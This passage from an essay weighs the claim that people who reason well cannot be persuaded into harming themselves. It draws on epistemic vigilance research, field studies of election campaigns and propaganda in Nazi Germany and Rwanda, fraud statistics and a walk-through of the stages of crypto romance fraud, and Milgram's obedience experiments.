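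The obvious defence is to ask about the total before paying anything, and it works if the answer is honest. But knowing the outcome in advance is not always enough. In a puzzle that the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may permanently turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every increase looks worthwhile, but eventually he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to the start. He can know this from the beginning, but to avoid it he must choose a stopping point and keep to it, even though one more step will still look worthwhile when he gets there.

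### New values

The remaining premise about evidence was that no honest evidence makes grave self-harm look like the best option to an ordinary person. Whether that is true depends on what the person wants, and a persuader may change that. A woman who cares most about her family and her work has no reason to give them up for a political movement. If spending months with its members leads her to care most about the movement, the same facts favour giving up her family and work. She can make that choice without believing anything false or reasoning badly from her new priorities.

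Once her values have changed, she may no longer be acting against her interests, just as a willing donor or a volunteer soldier is not. People also acquire new values from friends, books and their own children, and are often glad that they did. But being glad afterwards doesn't show that the change was harmless, because the most thorough manipulation would also leave its victims with no regrets.

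On the informed reading of interests, the persuader has harmed her if she would no longer accept her new values once she knew how she had come by them and had time to reflect away from the people who encouraged them. If both her old and her new values would survive that reflection, there may be no neutral standard for deciding whether she is worse off. The sceptic's better reply is that adults rarely change their deepest values because of what somebody tells them, a claim that observation could test.

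### Changed stakes

The opening premise leaves out inducements, but a payment or a threat can move people without misleading them. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post, describes how this happened to a man who writes the newsletter for Manifold, a play-money prediction market. He opened a market on whether Manifold users could persuade him to settle it as "yes", and promised to try hard to settle it as "no". He would have put his chances of holding out at about 80 per cent. He settled it as "yes", partly because users had pledged about $4,000 to charity and partly because one user had campaigned at length and met him in person.

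He and his readers disagreed about what this showed. One reader objected that if anyone can buy the result for $4,000, the experiment is little evidence about persuasion. The writer asked whether, if an AI system bribed him with researchers' money, the credit should go to the system or to the money. He also did himself no serious harm, since he gave in over a play-money market and charities benefited.

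Caplan's defender can exclude all such cases, but then the conclusion covers only words that carry no credible promise or threat, which leaves out blackmail.

### When sensible votes add up to a bad result

So far each person has decided alone, but in a group, people can lose because others respond sensibly to the same evidence. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal to pass. Like the prosecutor, the politician decides what to investigate but cannot hide the result.

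Their first example has three voters, A, B and C, and three equally likely situations. Each situation favours a different voter, who gains 1.1 if the proposal passes while the other two lose 1 each. If it fails, everyone gets 0. Without further information, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = −0.3 from the proposal, so all three vote against it. If they knew the true situation, the two losers would vote it down.

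The politician instead designs an investigation that rules out one of the two false situations, chosen at random. Suppose it rules out the situation that favours C. A and B are now equally likely to be the winner, so each expects to gain (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 and votes in favour. C votes against and is outvoted. Whichever situation the investigation rules out, two of the three voters vote in favour, so the proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

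Nobody misread the evidence or voted against their own expected interest. A voter cannot protect herself by ignoring the investigation, because the other two will act on it. The voters could agree beforehand to reject the proposal unless the investigation reveals everything, but after a partial result, two of them would want to break the agreement.

Alonso and Câmara prove more generally that, under simple majority rule, a majority of voters never gains from the politician's influence and sometimes loses. This can happen even if all the voters would agree on the right decision once they knew the truth. If the proposal needs unanimous support, the politician has to convince everyone at once, so no voter is worse off on average than without the investigation. The model assumes that voters cannot investigate for themselves. The result does not show that any voter harmed herself by listening,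 since her losses come from other people's votes. It therefore does not contradict Caplan's claim about individuals, but it shows that a group of careful people can still be led to a decision that is bad for all of them.

### "They were not really reasoning"

A person led into harm in these ways can still have reasoned well, though a sceptic may say that she was not really reasoning. The buyer thought the seller was right 80 per cent of the time. If that had been true, the same steps from the same evidence would have gained her about 4.5 on average. Her reasoning does not become worse because this particular seller says "good" about everything. Someone who calls her reasoning good in one case and bad in the other is judging how much she knew about the seller, or how lucky she was.

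The reply is fairer to the man with present bias, because he breaks a rule that we can state in advance. His preference between two options should not reverse just because one of them has become immediate. But most people break that rule at times. If "reasoning" requires always following it, judging every source correctly and never changing one's values under pressure, then hardly anyone reasons, and we can't learn what persuaders can do to actual people from the claim that reasoning people can't be led into harm. If "reasoning" means only the competence of an adult who manages their own affairs, then the buyer was reasoning, and the claim is false.

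The weaker claim, that people who reason well are rarely persuaded into serious harm, could still be true. Competent adults may usually judge sources well enough, and stop soon enough, to avoid serious harm when nobody is paying or threatening them. If so, we would expect people to demand stronger evidence when they have more to lose, discount speakers who profit from being believed, and notice when several messages come from one source. We would also expect only a small share of the people whom persuaders reach to suffer serious harm, even when the persuader is skilled and has months to work.

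## Epistemic vigilance and the record of propaganda

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have a set of mental checks for deciding whether to believe what others tell them. These checks, which they call epistemic vigilance, might enable competent adults to judge sources well enough to avoid serious harm. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, has since applied the idea to persuasion in general in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017). He rejects a tradition, running from ancient Greece to Marxism, that portrays people as strongly gullible, and he points to how often propaganda and advertising fail. If he is right, epistemic vigilance explains why people who reason well are rarely persuaded into serious harm, which is the sceptic's weaker claim, and the failures of propaganda and advertising are evidence for it.

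### Why listening has to pay

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mercier gave an evolutionary argument that he credits to Richard Dawkins and a colleague. Communication lasts only if both senders and receivers benefit from it on average. Otherwise, senders would evolve to stop signalling or receivers would evolve to ignore the signals, much as cave animals can lose their sight. Humans rely on what others tell them for almost everything they do, so listening must have benefited them, which was possible only if they could sort good messages from bad ones.

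Signals can work even between enemies if they are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or lame gazelle can't do this, so the jump is good evidence that the gazelle would outrun the pack. A foetus and its mother share far more interests, but the foetus gains by taking more food than suits her and has no honest way to signal how much it needs. Both produce large amounts of hormones to counteract each other, and the mother ends up giving about as much as she would have anyway.

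Chimpanzees mostly ignore a person who points to help them find something, because they have little reason to trust one another. If our ancestors were similar, Mercier argues, humans came to believe more of what they heard because they got better at checking it, rather than starting out gullible and slowly becoming more suspicious. Sperber and colleagues compare this to a crowded street, where we walk calmly among strangers only because everyone is watching where everyone else is going.

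Like Good's theorem, this argument is about averages. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 messages a woman accepts benefit her by 1 unit each, and the other harms her by 500. Accepting them all leaves her 499 units better off, so evolution would not stop her listening. Evolution would also favour screening out the harmful message if that took little effort, so we should expect some protection against ruinous advice. But we have no reason to expect complete protection, especially from tricks that were rare or unknown when the checks evolved.

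### What listeners check

Mercier calls the most basic check plausibility checking, in which a listener compares a message with what she already believes. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in her garden has to picture it to understand the sentence, and the picture clashes with what she knows about gardens. Sperber and colleagues think that understanding a message already brings the relevant background beliefs to mind, so checking it takes little extra effort. If the clashing message comes from someone the listener trusts, she has to doubt either that person or her own belief. For example, if she believes that Gil is a doctor and her friend Lucy tells her that he is only 22, she must doubt either Lucy or Gil's medical training.

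An experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues seems to show the opposite, that people believe first and check later. Participants read supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When they were distracted during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to make the effort, because they could infer nothing from learning that such a sentence was false. When later experimenters used statements that are informative even when false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

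This fits the prediction that people check more carefully when a message matters to them, although remembering a sentence correctly is very different from protecting one's savings. Plausibility checking stops claims that clash with what the listener believes, but does little against a lie that fits those beliefs, such as forged accounts for a company she already thinks is sound.

Listeners also judge arguments. In laboratory studies that Mercier describes, people get a short logical problem wrong and feel sure of their answer, but change their minds quite readily when someone explains the right one. He and Sperber think reasoning evolved so that speakers could find convincing arguments and listeners could evaluate them. That would explain why people look mainly for arguments that support their own side, which would be a strange habit if reasoning evolved to help individuals find the truth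 on their own. But a listener can evaluate only the arguments she hears, and, as Wojtowicz's work on one-sided cases suggested, finding what a persuader left out can take much more effort.

To judge a speaker's competence, people consider who had access to the facts and who has been right before. Sperber and colleagues review studies in which even three-year-olds prefer informants with a good record. Adults can be too cautious. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then see someone else's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average, although halfway would make more sense if the other person knows as much as they do. If the two can talk, the better-informed one has more influence.

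The remaining check is whether the speaker has an incentive to mislead. A poker player won't believe even a brother who advises him to fold, though outside the game the brother has good reason to stay trustworthy. The listeners in the cheap-talk models used this check to protect themselves.

Epistemic vigilance works poorly when speakers hide what they want. Sperber and colleagues found that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. People form an opinion of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second, and these opinions correlate at 0.73 with those of people who can look for as long as they like. The judgements are therefore consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Mercier himself once gave twenty euros to a man in the street who claimed to be a doctor who had lost his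 wallet.

### Beliefs that people profess but seldom act on

If these checks work well, it is puzzling that so many people believe strange things. Mercier explains this by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them without thinking, as when a man hears that his wife is at home tonight and plans accordingly. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these affect their behavior much less.

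He gives conspiracy theories as an example. An employee who sees her boss shredding documents is likely to keep quiet out of fear. But people who claim that the CIA organised the attacks of September 11 publicly accuse a supposedly murderous and all-powerful agency, and do not seem to fear for their lives. Similarly, many Christians sincerely believe in hell but risk it for small pleasures.

People may profess such beliefs for the company or status they bring. Making an outrageous claim can also prove loyalty to a group, because it alienates everyone else and leaves the person with nowhere else to go. Mercier thinks that competition to flatter a dictator may explain why a North Korean official said former leader Kim Jong-il could teleport, though the official would have been shocked to see him do it.

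Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, asked whether it was a bait-and-switch to set these beliefs aside. Mercier partly agreed. He said that people check a belief less carefully when it has few consequences for them, and that false beliefs that don't harm their holders can still do great damage to society. The distinction is useful for the question of self-harm, because knowing how many people hold absurd beliefs is little help in estimating how many have acted against their interests. But we need to know in advance which beliefs are reflective. If we call a belief reflective only after seeing that nobody acts on it, then "people seldom act on reflective beliefs" is true by definition.

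Some false beliefs do lead to action. When George Washington had a throat infection in 1799, his doctors drained about two and a half litres of his blood, and he died. Mercier argues that persuasion was not the main cause of bloodletting. About a third of the world's cultures have practised it, many without hearing of the Greek and Roman physicians who recommended it, so he thinks the idea of removing something from a sick body appeals to people everywhere. That may explain where the belief came from, but it is less reassuring about persuasion, because a quack can make money from a mistaken intuition without having to create it.

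### Strangers and mass media

One objection is that the checks evolved among people who knew each other and expected to meet again. Most people now hear constantly from strangers, some of whom have professional help in persuading their audience. Wiblin compared this with diet. Our ancestors' tastes led them to healthy food, but the same tastes are a poor guide in a shop full of snacks designed by food scientists.

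Mercier accepts that there is a mismatch but thinks its effects are modest. Even overweight people, he says, mostly miss their calorie target by only about 10 per cent. He thinks the usual mistake with information is to reject something true. People who refuse vaccines or believe that an election was stolen have normally heard the correct account as well. People mostly stick to what they already thought when a message comes from an unknown source with unclear motives and there is no time for a proper argument.

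Trusting too little may also stop people from learning whom to trust. Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging who deserved trust.

Mercier's reply has two weaknesses. First, the same mistake can count as either kind of error. Someone who hears both that a vaccine is dangerous and that it is safe, and believes the warning, has rejected a true message and accepted a false one. Second, the reply is about how often people make each kind of error, while the sceptic's claim is about serious harm. An investor who turns down a hundred good opportunities and accepts one fraudulent one may lose more from the fraud than from the missed opportunities.

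Other critics accept that people are vigilant but think deception still has many opportunities to succeed. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a response to Mercier's book, discusses his example of nearly identical brands of toothpaste or soda. A shopper loses nothing by choosing the brand with the more appealing advertisement, so the advertiser can profit without fooling anyone. The reviewer agrees that this is not gullibility, but points out that responding to such small cues creates opportunities for manipulation. The reviewer also doubts that we can learn much about how deception evolved from failed mass persuasion, because a liar who knows his victim can adapt the lie to her and try again when she objects, while a poster has to address everyone at once.

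People may also stop being vigilant within particular groups. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes a movement so hostile to dissent that even a neutral observer struggled to interview its members or get into its officially public meetings. Its members seemed to have replaced their normal vigilance with "epistemic recklessness". If that can happen to ordinary people, vigilance may work well on average and still fail when someone most needs it.

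### How to measure persuasion

To test these claims against real campaigns, we need a way to compare them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of evidence from outside the laboratory, use the persuasion rate. Of the people a message reached who were not already going to do what it asks, this is the share who did so because of it. The formula compares a treatment group, T, with a control group, C:

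f = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ [(eT − eC) × (1 − y₀)]

In this formula, f is the persuasion rate in per cent, yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action, and eT and eC are the shares who receive the message. y₀ is the share who would take the action without any message. Researchers often cannot observe y₀, so they use yC.

Suppose a campaign's posted reminders to vote reach 10 per cent of the 10,000 people in its treatment group and nobody in the control group, and 80 per cent of people would vote anyway. Turnout is only 1 percentage point higher in the treatment group, but the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 per cent. The reminders reached 1,000 people, of whom 200 would have stayed at home, and 100 of those 200 voted.

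The table gives some of the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated from other researchers' studies.

| Message | Action | Control group | Treatment group | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits for a university centre, North Carolina, 2004 | Gave money | 0% (assumed) | 10.8% | 29.7% |
| Door-to-door canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 44.8% | 47.2% | 15.6% |
| Fox News on cable, 28 US states, 1996–2000 | Voted Republican | 56.0% | 56.4% | 11.6% |
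| NTV, an independent television station, Russia, 1999 | Voted for anti-Putin parties | 10.7% | 17.0% | 7.7% |
| 17 clothing catalogues instead of 12, infrequent US customers, 2002 | Bought something | 33.9% | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| One to three cards by post, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 42.2% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| Loan offer with a woman's photograph, South Africa, 2003 | Applied for a loan | 8.5% | 9.1% | 0.7% |

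The rates for the two television channels are also adjusted for the use of vote shares, so the simple formula will not reproduce them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow assumed that everyone had read a letter or catalogue when the actual number of readers was unknown, so those rates are minimum estimates. They warn that a method's persuasion rate varies with the message, the sender and what the audience already believes.

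Most of these actions either require little sacrifice or benefit somebody else. The loan offer is closer to a test of whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. The photograph gave customers no information about the loan, but adding it raised applications as much as offering an interest rate of 4.5 per cent instead of 6.5. It changed the decision of only about 6 people in every 1,000, however. Whether they were worse off depends on why they needed the money.

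The standard measure also often overstates the true causal rate, as *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish a forward rate from a backward one. The forward rate leaves out people who would have acted anyway, and the backward rate leaves out people who would not act even after the message. In the reminder example, the forward rate is 100 out of 200, or 50 per cent. Since 900 of the 1,000 recipients voted, the backward rate is 100 out of 900, or about 11 per cent. A message can therefore persuade half of the people who would not otherwise have acted and still account for only a small share of those who acted.

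### Election campaigns

The best evidence for weak effects comes from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments tested real campaigns' letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements, mostly by choosing at random who would receive them. Rival candidates did not know who was in which group, so they could not hide an effect by responding with their own advertisements.

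Contact in the last two months before a general election raised a candidate's vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. On that estimate, a campaign wins about one vote for every 800 people it contacts. If half of those people already supported the candidate, the persuasion rate is about 0.26 per cent. The results varied between studies no more than chance would explain, so there was little sign that some campaigns had found a method that worked. Kalla and Broockman's own experiments, which tested long doorstep conversations, also found an average effect of about zero.

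Other contests gave different results:

| When campaigns contacted voters | Average effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
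| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Only the interval for ballot measures, in which voters decide on a proposed law, excludes zero. The options in these votes have no party labels. Kalla and Broockman argue that in general elections most voters learn what they need to know from the label, and that by the last weeks they have heard both sides' main arguments. Early contact can persuade people for a while, but the effect fades as other messages reach them.

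Campaigns can sometimes win more votes by identifying which voters they can persuade. In one state, the canvassing organisation that worked with Kalla and Broockman ran experiments early in the campaign to find which groups of voters responded, then focused on them. This produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets by polls and intuition.

Advertising experiments have also found small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context, Message*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments, repeating the test weekly during the campaign. The average effect was small, and it stayed small regardless of the advertisement's sponsor, audience or message. A later list of *Errata* corrects eight numbers but changes none of the conclusions. Coppock (2019),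 in *Persuasion in Parallel*, claims more broadly that persuasive information moves people of all kinds in the same direction and by about the same amount.

Small differences in how well advertisements persuade can still matter to a campaign. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Tappin, Slezak and colleagues analysed every experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked modestly better than others, and it was hard to predict which without testing. The journal version, Hewitt (2024), concludes that testing mainly helps campaigns with enough money to show the most effective advertisements to large audiences.

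These results support Mercier's view that mass persuasion is difficult, but they are only indirect evidence about whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests. A voter who switches candidates has not necessarily done so. She also has little reason to be careful, because her vote will almost never decide the result. If people are this hard to persuade when so little is at stake, they may be harder still to talk into something dangerous. But party loyalty and rival campaigns help voters resist persuasion, and someone approached privately may have neither.

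### Propaganda under dictatorship and in war

Mercier even claims that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience. Economists who have studied the effects of the broadcasts disagree. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues compared parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception. Before 1933, the democratic government controlled political broadcasts, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party took control of radio, and by the election of 5 March it was helping the Nazis instead.

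The reversal is strong evidence because it happened in the same places within five weeks. If good reception had merely been more common in towns that disliked the Nazis, radio access should not have started to favour the party. Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. But the effect depended on what listeners already thought, and was greatest where antisemitism had long been common. In places with little history of antisemitism, the broadcasts reduced support for Nazi policies. Even in March 1933, when the Nazis controlled radio and storm troopers were intimidating their opponents, the party won only 43.9 per cent of the vote.

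People who denounced their neighbours harmed others, and some gained by it. The voters are a harder case, because many Germans later suffered terribly under the government they had helped into power, and some would have voted differently if they had known what it planned. By the informed standard, these voters were led to act against their interests. But each gave up almost nothing by casting one vote, so they are less like a person who agrees to ruin himself than like the three voters whose separate, sensible choices left them all worse off.

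Control of information probably helped the Nazis, since radio listeners could no longer hear a reply. The Russian result in the table also suggests that such control matters. NTV gave viewers a political alternative to state television, and it changed more votes than American campaigns usually do when everyone has already heard both sides. But a monopoly on information does not guarantee persuasion. During the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners, kept them awake and made them read Mao for hours, and by Mercier's account hardly any became communists. The prisoners had strong reasons to distrust their captors.

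Children have fewer such defences. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare Germans born at different times. Those who grew up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to hold extreme antisemitic views. The difference was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before the First World War.

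The surveys cannot separate the effect of school lessons from that of the Hitler Youth, films and radio, which all reached the same children. They do suggest that the effect lasted half a century, even though German governments taught the opposite for much of that time. The effect is what one would expect from Mercier's account of how people check messages. A child knows little that could make a teacher's claim seem implausible, and usually has good reason to think that teachers are competent and well-meaning. Holding these beliefs did the pupils little harm, while the people the regime taught them to hate were murdered.

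Rwanda is the most frequently cited case for the power of propaganda. In 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of at least half a million people there, most of them Tutsi, and the radio station RTLM encouraged the killers. Hills blocked the station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby, which allowed David Yanagizawa-Drott to compare reception with later prosecutions for violence in *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014). He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 per cent of the participation in the genocide. This figure is similar to a backward rate, since it is the share of people's actions that was due to the message.

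He also found that the broadcasts increased militia violence in villages near those that could receive them, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. People in the neighbouring villages had not heard the station, so it cannot have changed their minds directly. More likely, the broadcasts helped people who were already willing to kill to organise, partly by showing them that others would join in.

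In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the common belief that hate radio caused the genocide. He examined where people could hear RTLM, when the violence began and what the station broadcast, and interviewed perpetrators. He concluded that radio had some influence, but only in combination with other pressures, and that face-to-face mobilisation mattered more. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is compatible with this, as it attributes about nine-tenths of the participation to other causes. The estimate is also based on where the signal could reach, which only approximates who was listening.

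The perpetrators killed other people, and some took their victims' property. Others joined because they feared what would happen if they refused. This is inducement, and it would have worked even on someone who believed nothing RTLM broadcast. Many perpetrators later went to prison, but they had little reason to expect that while the authorities were urging them on. The broadcasts therefore contributed to enormous harm even though they did not have to persuade listeners to sacrifice themselves.

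## Fraud, obedience and cults

Fraudsters ask their victims to give up their own money, whereas propagandists mostly ask people to harm somebody else or cast a vote that requires almost no sacrifice. Every year, many thousands of adults who manage their own affairs give money to fraudsters after exchanging messages with a stranger. Other people have confessed to crimes they did not commit, and some have died, after somebody talked to them. If the strongest version of the sceptic's claim is true, all of these people either failed to reason or acted because of something besides words.

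### What fraud costs

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of online crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than the year before (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Some of these crimes, such as data breaches, involve little or no persuasion, and others are extortion, which works by threats. Investment fraud, which is more relevant here, accounted for 72,984 complaints and $8.65 billion in losses, or about $118,500 per complaint. Romance fraud and similar abuses of trust accounted for another 23,159 complaints and $929 million.

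The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, gathers fraud reports from the public and other agencies. Its statement to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), gives totals of 3 million reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses. The FTC's database includes complaints from IC3, so adding its total to the FBI's figure would count some losses twice.

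Both totals leave out victims who never complain. The FTC (2025) describes a study that compared customer records from nine of its fraud cases with the complaints it had received. Only 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 per cent where it was higher. If those rates hold for everyone, Americans lost $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it, the figure falls to $31.3 billion. The estimates are so far apart because nobody knows how many people with losses that large don't report them. Those who did made up 13 per cent of people reporting a loss but lost 93 per cent of the money.

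Even a perfect count of victims would not give a persuasion rate without a count of the people the fraudsters reached. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, avoided this problem by staging a fraud. They wrote to 644 older people in the Chicago area in the name of an invented government agency, then had an agent phone each of them about suspicious activity on their retirement file. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing and did not know the fraud was part of it.

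More than two-thirds of the sample, 441 people, neither answered nor called back. Of the 203 who spoke to the agent, 97 were sceptical and 106, just over half, cooperated without any sign of doubt. About 12 per cent of the sample gave personal information, and nearly 5 per cent, or around 15 per cent of those who spoke to the agent, gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

These rates are far higher than those in the studies of election campaigns, but they measure something much less serious than losing one's savings. The researchers counted people as cooperating if they merely confirmed that they had not changed their account. The participants were also almost 86 years old on average, and 82 of them had dementia. But Yu and colleagues point out that real fraudsters would use the name of a real agency, which should make them more convincing.

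### A long investment fraud, stage by stage

Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost its victims $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud in the FBI's figures. The fraudster usually makes contact through a text message, a social media site, an advertisement or a dating app. Most people presumably ignore these approaches. Those who reply have shown that they are curious, lonely or short of money, so they are not typical of the people contacted.

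Then the fraudster builds trust. In romance frauds this can take months or years of intense contact, according to *Romance Scams*, a paper on the psychology of these crimes. In one study it describes, many victims saw the fraudster as an ideal partner they could tell anything. Someone who judges strangers by their incentives will find no reason to distrust him, because he has not yet asked for money. In ordinary life, patience and kindness like his are real evidence of good character, because few people would fake them for so long.

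The next stage is a small success. The victim puts some money into what looks like a trading platform, and the screen shows a profit. Some fraudsters also let the victim withdraw a little. Suppose a man starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the platform is genuine. He assumes that a genuine platform would certainly pay him and that a fake one would do so only 10 per cent of the time. When the money arrives, Bayes' theorem gives:

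P(genuine | it pays) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

He has sensibly tested the platform with a sum he could afford to lose. But if fraudsters routinely pay out small sums to get larger ones, the payment is not evidence that the platform is genuine, and his estimate should still be 30 per cent. Like the buyer who trusted the seller's word, he has reasoned correctly from a mistaken belief about how his evidence came about.

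At 81 per cent a much larger stake seems reasonable, and the fraudsters may offer a loan to increase it further. FBI agents who contacted victims in 2025 stopped one from selling her house to invest $500,000 and another from cashing in $750,000 of retirement savings. Neither step would have seemed sensible at the outset, when the victims had only a stranger's promise to judge by, but by then they had what appeared to be their own record of success.

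When victims try to withdraw their money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees. If a man believes he has $200,000 in his account, paying $20,000 to release it is worthwhile as long as he thinks the chance of getting the money is above 10 per cent. He can decide this without being irrational about what he has already spent, but many people are irrational about past spending. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre and gave randomly chosen buyers a discount. Those who paid full price went to about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for the others, although the money was gone in either case. A fraud victim has the same reluctance to waste what he has paid, and stopping would also mean admitting that a friend or lover never existed. Most victims in the study that *Romance Scams* describes were more upset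 about losing the relationship than the money.

This kind of fraud violates the premise about belief. The victims' goals do not change. They usually want a secure old age or somebody to share it with, and they choose what looks like the best way to get it. The premise about honest evidence still holds, because no honest evidence would have favoured the investment, but the victims did not discount the dishonest evidence. Romance fraud also gives victims someone new to care about, and some may send money partly for the fraudster's sake.

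There is also little doubt that the victims acted against their interests, as they would have judged them had they known the facts. In 2025 the FBI told 3,780 people that they were caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them had not known. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. If victims stop paying once they learn of the fraud, they had been paying because they did not know about it.

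### Who falls for fraud

As far as education is concerned, research on victims gives little support to one possible defence of the sceptic's claim, that only foolish or badly educated people fall for such things. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites two large studies of older people, one in which fraud victims tended to have fewer years of education and one in which they tended to have more. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud* found that victims in China were younger and less educated than other people. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, those who cooperated averaged 16.4 years of education and the sceptical group averaged 15.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

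The disagreement probably arises partly because different frauds reach different people. Investment fraudsters want to reach people with a pension to invest, who are better educated than average. Of the 31 American romance fraud victims Cole surveyed in *Scammed by Love* (2024), 22 had a college degree, and their average loss was $133,647. But she found them through social media and community groups, so they may not be typical.

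Mental ability seems to protect people somewhat more than schooling does. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults*, people with less education were more susceptible on a questionnaire, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for cognitive test scores. People with better cognitive scores tended to be less susceptible. Judges, Gallant and colleagues (2017) surveyed 151 older Canadians who managed their own finances for *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization*. Fraud victims rated their own cognitive abilities lower than non-victims did, but this is weaker evidence, because being cheated may make people think less of their own minds. The victims were also less conscientious, but no more trusting.

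Knowledge of fraud and money may also help. The people who cooperated in the Chicago experiment scored lowest on scam awareness, and the sceptical group scored highest on financial literacy. When the researchers left out participants with dementia, the difference in scam awareness remained, but the differences in financial literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant.

Intelligent people can still be defrauded. The psychologist Stephen Greenspan had just published *Annals of Gullibility*, a book about why people are duped, when he learned in December 2008 that he had lost about 30 per cent of his retirement savings to Bernard Madoff. Madoff had been paying earlier investors with later investors' money. Greenspan later said that he knew little about finance and had relied on people who seemed to know more. Relying on such people is usually sensible, but many of them had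 been deceived too.

Americans aged 60 and over are less likely than younger adults to report losing money to fraud, according to the FTC, and much more likely to report a fraud that they spotted in time. But those who do lose money lose more, with a median loss in 2024 of $900 for those aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over.

### Obedience in the laboratory

Some frauds depend more on authority than on affection. The FTC (2026) reports that some of the costliest begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and that victims then move their money to "protect" it. The psychologist Stanley Milgram began the best-known experiments on authority at Yale University in 1961.

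Milgram's volunteers thought they were taking part in a study of memory and punishment. An experimenter told each one to give another man an electric shock whenever the man made a mistake, and to raise the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of prompts that began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Psychiatrists Milgram consulted expected about one person in a thousand to continue to 450 volts. In the first experiment he published, in 1963, 26 of 40 men did.

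He went on to vary the situation, and obedience varied with it. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) includes these results:

| Condition | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer helps with the test | 92.5% |
| The victim is in another room and pounds on the wall | 65% |
| The victim is in another room and the volunteer hears his protests | 62.5% |
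| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer has to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| The experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
| An ordinary man gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other volunteers, who are actors, refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 0% |

*Meta-Milgram* (2014), by Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry, pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions and found that about 44 per cent of participants obeyed to the end. The famous figure of 65 per cent is typical of only some versions of the experiment.

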